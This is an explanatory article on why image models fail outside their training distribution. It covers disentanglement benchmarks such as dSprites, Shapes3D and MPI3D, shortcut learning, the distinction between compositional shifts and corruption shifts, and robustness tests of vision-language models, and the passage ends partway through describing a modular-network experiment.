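# Generalisation failures outside the training distribution and the disentanglement benchmarks that detect them

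## What is a factor of variation, and when is an input outside the training distribution?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers on inputs unlike the ones it learned from. Much of the research concerns images. A neural network, a program that adjusts many internal numbers to fit a set of examples, receives a picture and predicts something about it, such as the kind of object or its position. Networks often make almost perfect predictions on new pictures similar to their training examples, but fail on less similar pictures that a person finds no harder. To find the causes of these failures, researchers used collections of simple, controlled pictures whose makers recorded every property of every picture. Their earlier purpose was to test for disentanglement, the separation of those properties inside a model.

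### An image as the output of a process

A factor of variation, or factor for short, is a property of an input that can be changed independently of the others, such as an object's colour, size or position. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, argued that data arise from several underlying factors, and that most of what a learner finds out about one factor should hold across many settings of the others. For example, someone who knows what red looks like on a car does not need to learn it again for apples.

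Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained more than 2,000 models to find out how far neural networks live up to that expectation. Their description of an image fits on one line:

x = g(y)

Here y is the list of factor values, x is the image, and g is the process that produces x from y, like a graphics program that receives "heart, large, upright, top left" and draws it. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, and six factor values may be enough to determine all of them.

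A model f that predicts factors from images has to reverse this process, going from x to y. Ideally, f would be the inverse g⁻¹, which exists only if no two lists of factor values produce the same image. It would then recover every list that g accepts, but the training images determine f for only some of them.

The equation is an idealisation for ordinary photographs, since nobody has the full list y for a street scene. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) use a similar description in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They concede that a single list of concepts omits which attributes belong to which objects and how the objects are arranged in space, but defend it by arguing that a capable model should at least tell the basic concepts apart.

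### The training distribution and its support

The training distribution p_tr(y) gives the probability of each list of factor values y among the training images, and the test distribution p_te(y) gives its probability among the test images. The process g is the same for both. Suppose a training set contains only small hearts and large squares. The link between shape and size comes from the choice of training images, not from the graphics program. The same program can therefore produce a large heart at test time, even though the training set contained none.

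The training support is the set of factor combinations that occur in the training data, which are the lists y to which p_tr gives a probability above zero. An input is out of distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The shift is mild if, for example, nine in ten training hearts are small but only half the test hearts are, because the model has still seen hearts of both sizes. It is harder if large hearts never occurred in training, because a large test heart then lies outside the support. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term compositional generalisation for the harder case, and applies it only where the training and test supports have no combination in common.

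The usual way to check a model does not reach that far. A developer sets aside a random part of the data, trains on the rest and measures the errors on the part set aside. What this estimates is an average,

R(f) = Σ p_tr(y) · loss(f(g(y)), y),

where the sum runs over all factor combinations and the loss measures how wrong the prediction is. Each combination counts in proportion to its probability in training. For a combination outside the support that probability is zero, so its term vanishes whatever the model answers. Take two models that agree on small hearts and large squares, and let one of them call every large heart a square. Their expected scores are identical.

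In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a held-out score as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random starting point of training. The models had equivalent held-out scores but behaved differently on specially designed tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. One of the models may well be right outside the support of the training distribution, but the held-out score can't be used to identify it. Any confidence in a model's behaviour there has to come from something else, such as the model's design or a test built for the purpose.

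In more than 5,000 training runs on six image datasets, Camposampiero and colleagues found that almost every model reached perfect accuracy in distribution, but none generalised properly to factor values absent from training.

### Counting the combinations

An obvious remedy would be to collect training images until no combination is missing. Multiplication rules it out for all but the smallest worlds, because the number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, drew white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background and varied five factors:

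3 shapes × 6 scales × 40 orientations × 32 horizontal positions × 32 vertical positions = 737,280 images.

The five factors have 113 values in total, and 40 well-chosen images can show every value at least once. Showing every combination takes more than 18,000 times as many. Each added factor multiplies the total by its number of values. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) gave the dSprites shapes four possible colours in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, which increased the collection to 2,949,120 images. In general, k factors with n values each have nᵏ combinations.

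Realistic scenes have far too many combinations of factors for a training set to cover. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, considered a program that renders a single object from 13 settings, among them camera pose, lighting and texture. With 1,000 values per setting, it could produce 10³⁹ different images. They estimate that a person sees about 10⁹ images a year. They note that the number of combinations may not matter for medical scans, since the pancreas always lies close to the duodenum and the surroundings hardly vary. For images in general, a model that has to see most combinations will never have enough data, but one that learned how each factor acts could in principle manage with a small share of them.

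dSprites is one of three collections on which much of the research rests. In Burgess and Kim (2018), *3D Shapes Dataset*, usually called Shapes3D, a single object stands in a simple room, and the colours of floor, wall and object vary along with the object's size and shape and the viewing angle. The third, MPI3D, comes from Gondal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, who wanted real photographs with the same degree of control. They built a closed rig with three cameras at different heights, a turntable that changed the background colour, and a robotic arm that held a 3D-printed object at its tip. The arm moved each of its two joints through 180 degrees in 40 steps while the cameras recorded. The same group also rendered two simulated versions of the rig, one realistic and one deliberately crude.

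| Dataset | Factors (number of values) | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4), viewing angle (15) | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), first arm joint (40), second arm joint (40) | 1,036,800 |

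All three datasets contain one image for every combination of factor values, so each forms a grid with one axis per factor. An experimenter can isolate the effect of one factor by varying it and holding the others fixed, as *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) does with Shapes3D. To test a model outside its training support, the experimenter removes a block of the grid, trains on the remainder and tests on the block, for which the correct answers are already known. With photographs from the web, nobody could be sure that the training data excluded every image belonging to the block. The drawback of this control is that the datasets show a small, simplified world in which all factors are independent and all values equally common.

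Because each combination appears only once in the dataset, a picture held out at random shows a combination that is missing from the training set, so strictly speaking it too lies outside the support. Researchers still count it as in distribution, because it was left out only by chance and the training set usually contains pictures that differ from it by one small step along some axis.

Even when a dataset contains every combination of factor values, a model can't always recover those values from an image. A dSprites square turned by 90 degrees looks exactly like one turned by 180 degrees, so no model can tell the two orientations apart. Schott and colleagues measured the effect with the R² score, on which 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On randomly held-out dSprites images, most of their models reached only about 0.70 to 0.95. When they restricted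 the rotations to less than 90 degrees, most scores rose to nearly 1, so the shortfall had come from the data. With or without the ambiguity, the models did much worse when images were held out systematically rather than at random. MPI3D avoids a similar ambiguity because its objects were mounted so that no axis of symmetry lined up with a joint of the robot arm.

### Encoders, decoders and disentangled representations

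A network's encoder turns the input into a list of numbers called a representation, or code, and its readout predicts the factors from that code. Together, the encoder and readout correspond to the inverse of g. Some models also have a decoder, which corresponds to g because it turns the code back into an image.

Most methods for learning disentangled codes build on the variational autoencoder, which trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder compresses each image into a short code, typically ten numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that code. A penalty keeps the codes close to a simple standard distribution. This training uses no factor labels. To test the codes, Schott and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a small network on top of it to predict the labelled factors. Their supervised models instead learn to predict the factors directly from the images.

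Uselis and colleagues use only linear readouts, which form weighted sums of the numbers in the code. They do this because a sufficiently powerful readout could memorise the right answers from almost any code, as long as different images have different codes. We could then infer little about the encoder from a good score.

A disentangled representation is an internal code in which separate parts stand for separate factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, described the intuition that a change in one factor of the input should change one part of the code. They added that no single formal definition was widely accepted, and *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports that this is still true. Most proposals share three properties: modularity (each part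 of the code captures at most one factor), compactness (one part is enough for each factor) and explicitness (the code keeps all the relevant information about the factors).

A code that represents an object's size s and horizontal position p as two separate numbers is disentangled. Suppose we replace these numbers with s + p and s − p. The new code keeps all the information, because a linear readout can recover s as half the sum of the new numbers and p as half their difference. But a change in size now changes both numbers, so the code is entangled. Locatello and colleagues proved that if the factors vary independently, there are always entangled codes that account for the same unlabelled images equally well, so the disentangled code cannot be identified from the images alone. A method that finds it relies on assumptions about the model and the data. Whether finding it helps with unfamiliar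 combinations of factors is a separate, empirical question.

### Shortcut learning

Researchers usually attribute a model's failures outside its training distribution to shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the objects by position and ignored their shape. It did well on similar test images but could only guess once the objects could appear anywhere. In a real-life example, a network that has learned to identify cows by the grass around them will miss a cow on a beach.

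Shortcuts arise when the training set has few or no examples of some combinations of factors. Scimeca and colleagues built training sets from coloured dSprites images in which several factors, including colour and shape, predicted the label equally well. Two of the three kinds of network they tested relied almost exclusively on colour. When tested on all combinations of the factors, these networks were nearly perfect if colour defined the correct label and at chance, one in three, if any other factor did. Networks can also rely on cues that people do not notice. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues recompressed the training photographs so that the compression settings matched the object class to varying degrees. The closer the match, the more the network's object recognition depended on traces of the compression.

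The idea that shortcut learning explains every failure outside the support is still a hypothesis, and Schott and colleagues present it as one. It fits best when two factors were correlated in training and the model relied on the wrong one. It fits less well when a network trained on small and medium hearts in every position and orientation mispredicts the size of a large one, since no other factor in its training images could have been used to predict size.

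## How does a blurred image differ from a new combination of familiar features?

Some images lie outside the training support only because they combine familiar features in a new way. Others contain a disturbance, such as blur, that no training image had. A small grid shows the difference. Take three shapes in three colours, and train a model on sharp images of six of the nine combinations:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
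|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | training | training | missing |
| Heart | missing | training | training |
| Square | training | missing | training |

Suppose the training images include red ellipses, red squares, green hearts and blue hearts, all equally sharp. A red heart is a new combination of a familiar shape and a familiar colour. In a table with shapes as rows and colours as columns, it fills a cell that was empty during training. A blurred green heart has a familiar shape and colour but a new level of sharpness. The table has no cell for it, so we would have to add a third axis for sharpness, on which all the training images sit at the same point.

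*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) defines compositional shift in a way that separates the two cases. A test set shows this shift if some of its combinations of factor values never occurred in training, each individual value did, and images of any given combination look the same in training and test. Red hearts meet these conditions, but blurred green hearts do not, because they look different from the green hearts in the training set.

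The same distinction applies to world models, which predict how an environment changes after an action. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained such models on recordings of an agent pushing a block to a target. In these recordings, the agent always moved towards the block when it was far away. The models did poorly when the agent's task was changed to avoiding the block, which required familiar positions and familiar movements in unfamiliar pairings. Nam and colleagues argue that a good world model should cope with such pairings, but that it may be unreasonable to expect it to cope with new factors.

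### Invariance and equivariance

A model is invariant to a change if its answer stays the same when the input changes. If b blurs an image x, a model f that ignores blur satisfies

f(b(x)) = f(x).

Equivariance means that the answer changes in step with the input. Suppose f reads the horizontal position of a heart and T moves the heart d pixels to the right. Then f should satisfy

f(T(x)) = f(x) + d.

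A single change to an image can require one of a model's outputs to change and another to stay the same. Schott and colleagues point out that when an object moves, the box the model draws around it should move by the same amount, but its label should not change.

If the task is to name the shape and colour, a blurred image only requires the model's answers to be invariant to blur. A new combination such as the red heart requires more if the model has to report both factors, because its shape output must ignore the colour while its colour output must follow the colour on any shape. A useless model can also easily achieve invariance alone, since one that always answers "heart" is perfectly invariant to blur.

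Designers can build some of these properties into a network. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so a shifted object produces a shifted response. Pooling then summarises the responses over a region and discards the exact position. This is harder for other changes, such as rotation in three dimensions. A camera records only a flat projection of a rotating object, and Schott and colleagues note that equivariance to such rotation is not easy to build in for the MPI3D photographs.

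Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the task. Camposampiero and colleagues divide factors by whether they determine the answer, and look for missing combinations only among those that do. By their rule, a red heart is a new combination if the model has to name both shape and colour, but not if it only has to name the shape. Blur can also carry meaning. *Know What You do not Know* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about corrupted pictures, excludes motion blur and zoom blur because they may alter what a picture means, but keeps the blur of an unfocused lens.

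### Why a model should manage the red heart

Schott and colleagues base their benchmark on the fact that the image-generating process g is the same in training and test. The graphics program colours a heart red in the same way as it colours an ellipse. The six training cells show the effect of red and the outline of a heart, so a model that had learned these separately could identify the colour and shape of a red heart without further examples. A model that fails has not learned them separately.

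A failure on blurred images is weak evidence of whether a model learned the factors it was trained on. Blurred images come from b(g(y)), and the training images contain no information about b. Even the exact inverse of g is undefined for a blurred heart, because g never produces one. Two models could both have learned perfectly how shape and colour affect an image and still give different answers for the blurred heart. Errors on blurred images may, however, be just as harmful in use as errors on new combinations.

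The training images arguably do not force a model to learn the mechanism either, since the rule "nothing is ever a red heart" fits all six training cells. Ordinary training even favours that rule. Mahajan and colleagues observe that a classifier trained to predict the combination as a whole learns to give unseen combinations a probability of zero.

To get further, a model needs an assumption about how the factors combine. Mahajan and colleagues assume that each factor contributes its own term to the logarithm of an image's probability, and that these terms add up, apart from a constant for each combination. The terms for a missing cell then follow from three cells that the model has seen:

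red heart = red ellipse − green ellipse + green heart

The two ellipses cancel, as do the two greens, leaving red and heart. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, a model that fits the seen combinations exactly is also right about every combination that can be written as such a sum with weights adding up to 1 (here 1 − 1 + 1). They also prove that the guarantee does not extend to other combinations.

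All three empty cells of the grid can be derived from the combinations in the training set. If the training set had contained only red ellipses, green hearts and blue squares, none of the other six could be. It is therefore reasonable to expect a model to handle a missing cell here, but this depends on the factors acting separately and on training including enough combinations. A blurred image is different because no sum of sharp images yields one, however many cells the training set covers.

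### Three shifts and the probabilities they change

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, use the same three shapes and three colours as their running example. They write the joint distribution of factors and images as

p(y, x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

The term p(x | y) plays the role of g, and they assume that it never changes. Every shift is then a change in p(y). If the model has to name the shape, and colour is the nuisance factor, p(y) splits further:

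p(shape, colour) = p(shape | colour) · p(colour).

In the test set, all nine cells are equally likely. The training set can depart from this in three ways:

| Shift | Example in the grid | Term that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | most red shapes are ellipses, most green shapes are hearts | p(shape \| colour) |
| Low-data drift | only a handful of shapes are red | p(colour) |
| Unseen data shift | no shape is red | p(colour), which is zero for red |

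Unseen data shift is the extreme case of low-data drift. Wiles and colleagues treat it separately because it is common in practice, for instance when a model trained on tissue images from some hospitals has to work in another. They also require the training set to contain at least two values of the nuisance factor, so that the model has a chance to learn to ignore it. A model that has seen green and blue hearts can learn that colour doesn't affect shape. The sharp training images in our example have only one level of blur, so the blurred heart fails this condition and belongs to none of the three shifts.

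The effect of a shift also depends on which factor the model has to predict. On dSprites, all the methods Wiles and colleagues tried generalised perfectly when colour was the label and a shape was held back from training, but not when shape was the label and a colour was held back.

### A missing combination as an extreme spurious correlation

Suppose the six training cells are equally common. Each colour and each shape then makes up a third of the training images, as in the test set, but p(shape | colour) differs. Among red images, the probability of a heart is 0 instead of 1/3, and the probabilities of an ellipse and a square are 1/2 each. In the terms of Wiles and colleagues, this is a spurious correlation, strong enough to make one of the conditional probabilities zero.

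The size of the shift can be calculated with formulas from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*. They distinguish two kinds of shift in the features z that should not affect the answer. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two sets, and correlation shift from features that occur in both but go with different labels. With p for the training set, q for the test set and y for the label, the formulas for separate values are

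diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values z found in only one set,

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, over values z found in both.

Each lies between 0 and 1. For the grid, with shape as the label, they give:

| Training set | Test set | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nine cells, but only 10% of red images are hearts, and likewise for the other two rare cells | all nine cells equally | 0 | 0.23 |
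| six cells | all nine cells equally | 0 | 0.33 |
| six cells | only the three missing cells | 0 | 1 |
| six cells, sharp | the same six cells, blurred | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, red images are ellipses or squares in training and always hearts in the test. The differences for red add up to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, and green and blue give the same sum. With each colour weighted by 1/3, the total is 2, and half of that is 1. A test with only missing cells therefore has the largest possible correlation shift, and a test with only blurred images has the largest possible diversity shift.

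The correlation shift grows steadily as red hearts become rarer in the training data. A developer can compensate by showing the model the remaining red hearts more often. Wiles and colleagues weight each combination by its desired probability divided by its probability in training. This remedy stops working abruptly when the training data contains no red hearts, because there is no image to repeat and the formula divides by zero.

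Methods that help with one kind of shift also tend not to help with the other. Ye and colleagues found that most methods designed for generalisation outside the training distribution beat ordinary training on at most one of the two shifts.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, classify shifts differently, into four basic types: spurious correlation, imbalance between attributes, imbalance between classes, and "attribute generalization". They describe the last as an attribute being totally missing from training, but their formula only requires an attribute value to have zero probability given the label and its core features, which is also true of red among hearts. One of their image collections, NICO++, has at least one group without training images, and they list it under attribute generalisation but not under spurious correlation. Readers who compare results across papers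 have to check which combinations were absent from training, because they can't tell from the name of the shift.

### Borderline cases

If the grid has a third factor, size, and the training shapes are all small or medium, a large green heart tests extrapolation. If the training shapes are all small or large, a medium heart tests interpolation. In both cases, size varied in training, but the tested size did not occur. Mahajan and colleagues exclude these cases from compositional shift because the tested size was absent from training. Schott and colleagues include them in their benchmark because g is unchanged, and a model that has learned how size affects the image should be able to extend the pattern to a new size.

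A model can continue a pattern only if the values have an order. Shapes such as hearts and squares have none, so Schott and colleagues held back no values of shape, and none of any factor with only two values. There is also less reason to expect success than with a missing cell. A model can derive a red heart by addition from three cells it has seen, but it can't derive a large heart this way because none of the cells it has seen contains "large". It also has to assume something about the form of the size effect.

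Blur is a new feature only if the training data contains no blurred images. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted photographs from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), comes with the rule that models should not be trained on its corruptions, which keeps its blur new to them. If a developer adds blurred ellipses and blurred squares to the grid, sharpness becomes a factor with two known values, and a blurred heart becomes a missing cell, a new combination of familiar features.

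In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six alterations, including blur, noise and inverted colours, then tested them on images with several alterations at once. Each alteration was familiar and only the combination was new. Encouraging invariance by training the networks to produce similar internal codes for all versions of an image helped only slightly. In robotics, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) similarly treats the effect of two simultaneous perturbations as a question of compositional generalisation.

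For models trained on images from the web, it is often impossible to tell whether a test falls outside the training distribution. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that such collections contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so a good score on blur may reflect exposure rather than generalisation. They had to invent artificial distortions to find some that were probably new. The same uncertainty applies to style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, used a classifier to estimate that at least 7.9% of a collection of 200 million web images, about 16 million, were drawings, paintings and similar renditions, which older tests had treated as unfamiliar. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) runs into the same problem with models trained on Instagram photographs, because nobody can determine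 whether a test on renditions is a distribution shift without access to those photographs.

Showing that a combination is missing from the collection is even harder. One could show that blur is new by searching for a single property, but showing that red hearts are new would require knowing both the shape and the colour of every object.

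## How is robustness to new disturbances measured, and does it carry over to new combinations?

Researchers measure robustness to disturbances by taking test images that a model handles well, damaging them in known ways and counting how many more answers the model gets wrong. The questions and correct answers stay the same, so in most cases only the damage can explain a lower score.

### The design of a corruption benchmark

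Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern in 2019 with ImageNet-C. They applied families of disturbance (noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as compression) to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for object recognition, each at several grades of severity. Other groups then built corrupted versions of further datasets, from handwritten digits to street scenes. The simplest result of such a test is the drop in percentage points:

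drop = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on disturbed images.

ImageNet-C instead compares a model's errors with those of a fixed reference model, originally AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. For each type of disturbance c, the errors E are added up over the severities s and divided by the reference model's errors:

CE(c) = Σ E_model(c, s) / Σ E_reference(c, s).

The average over all types is the mean corruption error, on which 100% means as many errors as the reference.

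ImageNet-C was made for networks that name the object in a photograph. Many current systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 of them in *VLM-RobustBench*. The models have 4 to 30 billion parameters and come from four families whose weights are public. The researchers used 49 disturbances. Of these, 42 came in three severities and 7, such as turning the picture upside down, were either on or off, which gives 133 settings. The questions were multiple-choice, with 869 from MMBench, which depends heavily on what the picture shows, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has exam-style questions from 30 subjects. The main comparison covers nine of the models. The researchers separately analysed the other two, which reason at length before answering.

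The mean corruption error is a poor guide to robustness here. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B had the best value, with 62.9% of the errors of the reference model, Gemma-3-12B. But its error rate on clean images was already 63% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%), so nearly all of its advantage was present without any corruption.

Saxena and colleagues therefore add a measure that relates the drop to how much a model gains from seeing the picture at all. Many multiple-choice questions can be answered from their wording, so they also ran each model with the images removed:

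visual gain = accuracy on clean images − accuracy without images,

relative corruption error = drop / visual gain × 100%.

Molmo2-8B, for example, answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 40.0% without images, a visual gain of 48.4 points. The disturbance that lowered its accuracy most was a strong version of "upsample", a resampling operation that leaves artefacts in the picture. Accuracy fell by 33.9 points, so the relative corruption error is 33.9 / 48.4 = 70%. On MMMU-Pro, the same disturbance lowered the model's accuracy by only 5.6 points, but the visual gain was only 7.4 points, so the relative corruption error is 5.6 / 7.4 = 76%. On both benchmarks, the model lost about three quarters of its visual gain.

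A score of 100% means that a damaged picture is no better than none. Qwen3-VL-4B scored slightly above 100% on MMMU-Pro with two disturbances, yet its average over all 133 settings was −6.8%, as if damage usually helped. The measure divides by the model's visual gain, which was only 7.1 points on these questions, so a few answers either way can change the result a lot. It is more trustworthy on MMBench, where visual gains were above 40 points.

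### Which disturbances do the most harm

Glass blur displaces small details, as frosted glass does. Even its mildest version lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, whereas strongly darkening the picture lowered them by 1.6. Resampling and geometric distortion caused the largest losses. Every model lost between 26 and 34 points under strong upsampling and more than 23 under strong elastic distortion, which warps the picture. Heavy JPEG compression, which people notice easily, lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.3 points.

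A stronger version of a disturbance isn't always harder for a model, although corruption benchmarks had generally assumed that it is. With glass blur, the InternVL models lost 9.8 points at low severity, 8.3 at medium and 7.1 at high. Saxena and colleagues conclude that visible severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This is right when comparing one disturbance with another, but their counts show that severity still matters overall. Nine models and 42 graded disturbances give 378 pairs at each severity. At low severity, the model lost no more than one point in 304 pairs and more than ten in 2. At high severity, the numbers were 94 and 38. A developer can expect most mild disturbances to be harmless, but can't identify the exceptions by looking at the images.

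Small displacements are worse for these models than a large change in brightness. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini suspect this is because most of the models cut a picture into small patches and encode each one. Glass blur and warping rearrange what is inside the patches, while darkening leaves the spatial structure alone. Saxena and colleagues did not test this hypothesis by changing the encoder.

Some of the measured harm may come from the scoring rather than the models. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1. The benchmark keeps the original answers, although inverting the colours changes the correct answer to a question about the colour of a car, and mirroring a picture swaps "left" and "right". On such questions, the scoring requires invariance, so a model that correctly changes its answer with the picture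 (equivariance) is marked wrong.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. Qwen3-VL had severe failures in 3.8% of settings at both 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) blurred 100 pictures that a 7-billion-parameter model and a 500-million-parameter model had both handled correctly, and each model lost 3 points. A hundred pictures are too few to rule out a modest difference, and the two models also differed in design and numerical precision.

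*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results for leading commercial models. They gave 14 systems 273 questions that came with text, pictures or video, and sound, and damaged one or more of these channels. Six of the systems were Google Gemini models, and the other eight were open or openly accessible. On clean inputs, the Gemini models answered 75% to 84% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% to 75% for the others. Heavy visual noise lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, an average of 11.6 points for the Gemini models and 11.3 for the others. The best Gemini model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 84% to 74%. Defocus blur, the blur of an unfocused lens, lowered the Gemini models' accuracy by less than one point on average.

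Annotators for this test removed the damaged pictures they could not interpret, so missing information alone can't explain the models' losses on noise. All six commercial systems were Google's, so it is unknown how far the result extends to other companies' leading models. The ranking of disturbances also depends on the benchmark. In VLM-RobustBench, the Qwen models performed fairly well under strong noise but badly under warping, which Kang and colleagues did not include in the same form.

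### Does training against disturbances help with anything else?

Training can improve robustness to disturbances. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that its training method raised scores under noise, blur, weather and digital damage on all 11 benchmarks tested, for two model designs. One of these benchmarks had shown a slight loss on clean images. If such training also taught a model how the factors in an image work, it should help with new values and combinations of those factors.

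Schott and colleagues tested whether data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, helps convolutional networks extrapolate to factor values beyond the range seen in training. The alterations were blur, Gaussian noise, small shearings and the erasure of random patches. The researchers compared networks trained with and without augmentation on dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and CelebGlow, a set of computer-generated faces that vary in smile, age and hair colour. Augmentation did not significantly improve the average score on any of the four datasets. On some, it brought the scores of networks trained from different random seeds closer together, which Schott and colleagues attribute to the extra invariances leaving fewer possible solutions.

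This outcome makes sense because training on blurred copies teaches a model to predict the same size from a blurred image as from the sharp one, but does not teach it what a large heart looks like. A network that mistakes every large heart for a medium one can still be perfectly invariant to blur, as long as it makes the same mistake on the blurred copy. Augmentation also must not change the factors being predicted. The group could not shift the dSprites images sideways, for instance, because horizontal position was one of those factors.

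The experiment covers one type of network and one type of test. It leaves open whether the same augmentation would help with recombination.

A much larger study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 models to compare 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets. They used the three shifts of Wiles and colleagues: spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift. In their version of dSprites, the model had to name the shape, while the shifts affected object colour, background colour or size. The test sets contained all values in equal proportions.

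In this study, a method that helped against one of these shifts tended to help against the others, even if it was designed for only one. The most successful methods were general augmentation recipes not designed for any particular shift. On the controlled datasets, a plain network trained from scratch averaged 62.4% correct, and the same network with one of four such recipes averaged 69.8%. Group DRO, a specialised method meant to protect rare groups in the data, reached 63.3%.

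Jeon and colleagues also tested the four recipes on real-world images from wildlife cameras, satellites and tissue slides. When training started from scratch, all four did worse than the plain network, with an average of 51.2% against 53.9%. They helped only when the network had first been trained on ImageNet, where the average was 68.3% with the recipes and 61.6% without. The claim that augmentation works best on both synthetic and real data therefore depends on pretraining.

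The two findings are compatible because the studies required different things of their models:

| | Extrapolation experiment (2021) | Comparison of 26 algorithms (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Added to training | blur, noise, shearing, erasing | standard augmentation recipes |
| Model predicts | all factors | one label, such as shape |
| New in the test | values of the predicted factors beyond the training range | rare combinations, or rare or unseen values of factors other than the label |
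| Correct response | the output follows the factor to its new value | the output ignores the factor |
| Effect of augmentation | no significant gain | 7 points on controlled data; mixed on real data |

Suppose the training squares are nearly all red and the hearts nearly all blue, and the model has to name the shape. An augmentation that changes the colours produces green squares and purple hearts. Colour then predicts the shape less reliably, so the model does better if it ignores colour, and augmentation can teach this kind of invariance. It may also produce a few red hearts, so that combination is no longer new to the model at test time. Jeon and colleagues similarly argue that altered copies cover more of the possible inputs, so a test image is more likely to resemble one of them. However, changing colours does not teach a model to report a size it has never seen.

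Neither study settles whether models that are robust to new disturbances are also robust to new combinations. Jeon and colleagues did not test their controlled models on corrupted images, and because 1% of their training images were counterexamples to the spurious correlations, the combinations in question were rare rather than missing. Schott and colleagues reported no scores on blurred test images for their augmented networks. A direct answer would require scores for the same models on both blurred images and missing combinations. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that training for invariance can help when the model should ignore the unfamiliar factor, with no sign that it helps when the model has to report that factor.

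### Several shifts at once

Real-world shifts rarely occur one at a time. A wildlife camera at a new site may record both an unfamiliar background and a species that was rare in training. When Jeon and colleagues combined two or three shifts, most methods did worse than with one, but the drops in performance did not simply add up. Spurious correlation alone was harder than low-data drift and unseen data shift together, and adding either of these to spurious correlation made almost no further difference.

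This may be because a network that infers shape from colour, like the colour-reliant networks of Scimeca and colleagues, already performs at chance on such test sets, so a further shift can lower its accuracy only slightly. If so, a developer who fixes only the milder problem will see hardly any improvement until the dominant one is fixed too.

Kang and colleagues found that when the picture was very noisy, all 14 systems did worse with mildly damaged text than with badly damaged text. One possible explanation is that the models rely on the text as long as it seems usable, then turn to the picture. The experiment recorded only the models' answers, so it can't confirm this. It does show that one can't predict the harm from a combination of disturbances by adding up the harm from each.

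### When blur becomes a familiar factor

When a network fails any of these tests of combined corruptions, it is hard to tell whether it cannot handle the combination or cannot handle the individual corruptions. Mason and colleagues' experiment avoids this difficulty because the training data included each corruption on its own.

The networks had to recognise handwritten characters, everyday objects or the faces of 388 people. The six corruptions were changed contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. With the clean images, this made seven training sets. The test used 160 combinations of corruptions, made up of all 30 ordered pairs, a sample of 40 combinations of three, and 30 each of four, five and six. Order matters because blurring a noisy image gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one.

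The group compared three ways of training:

- Ordinary training on all seven sets together.
- Contrastive training, the method based on invariance, which also rewards similar internal codes for all versions of an image.
- A modular network. It first learns from clean images and is then frozen. For each corruption, a small extra module learns to turn the code of a corrupted image back into the code of the clean one. For an image with several corruptions, the matching modules run one after the other.

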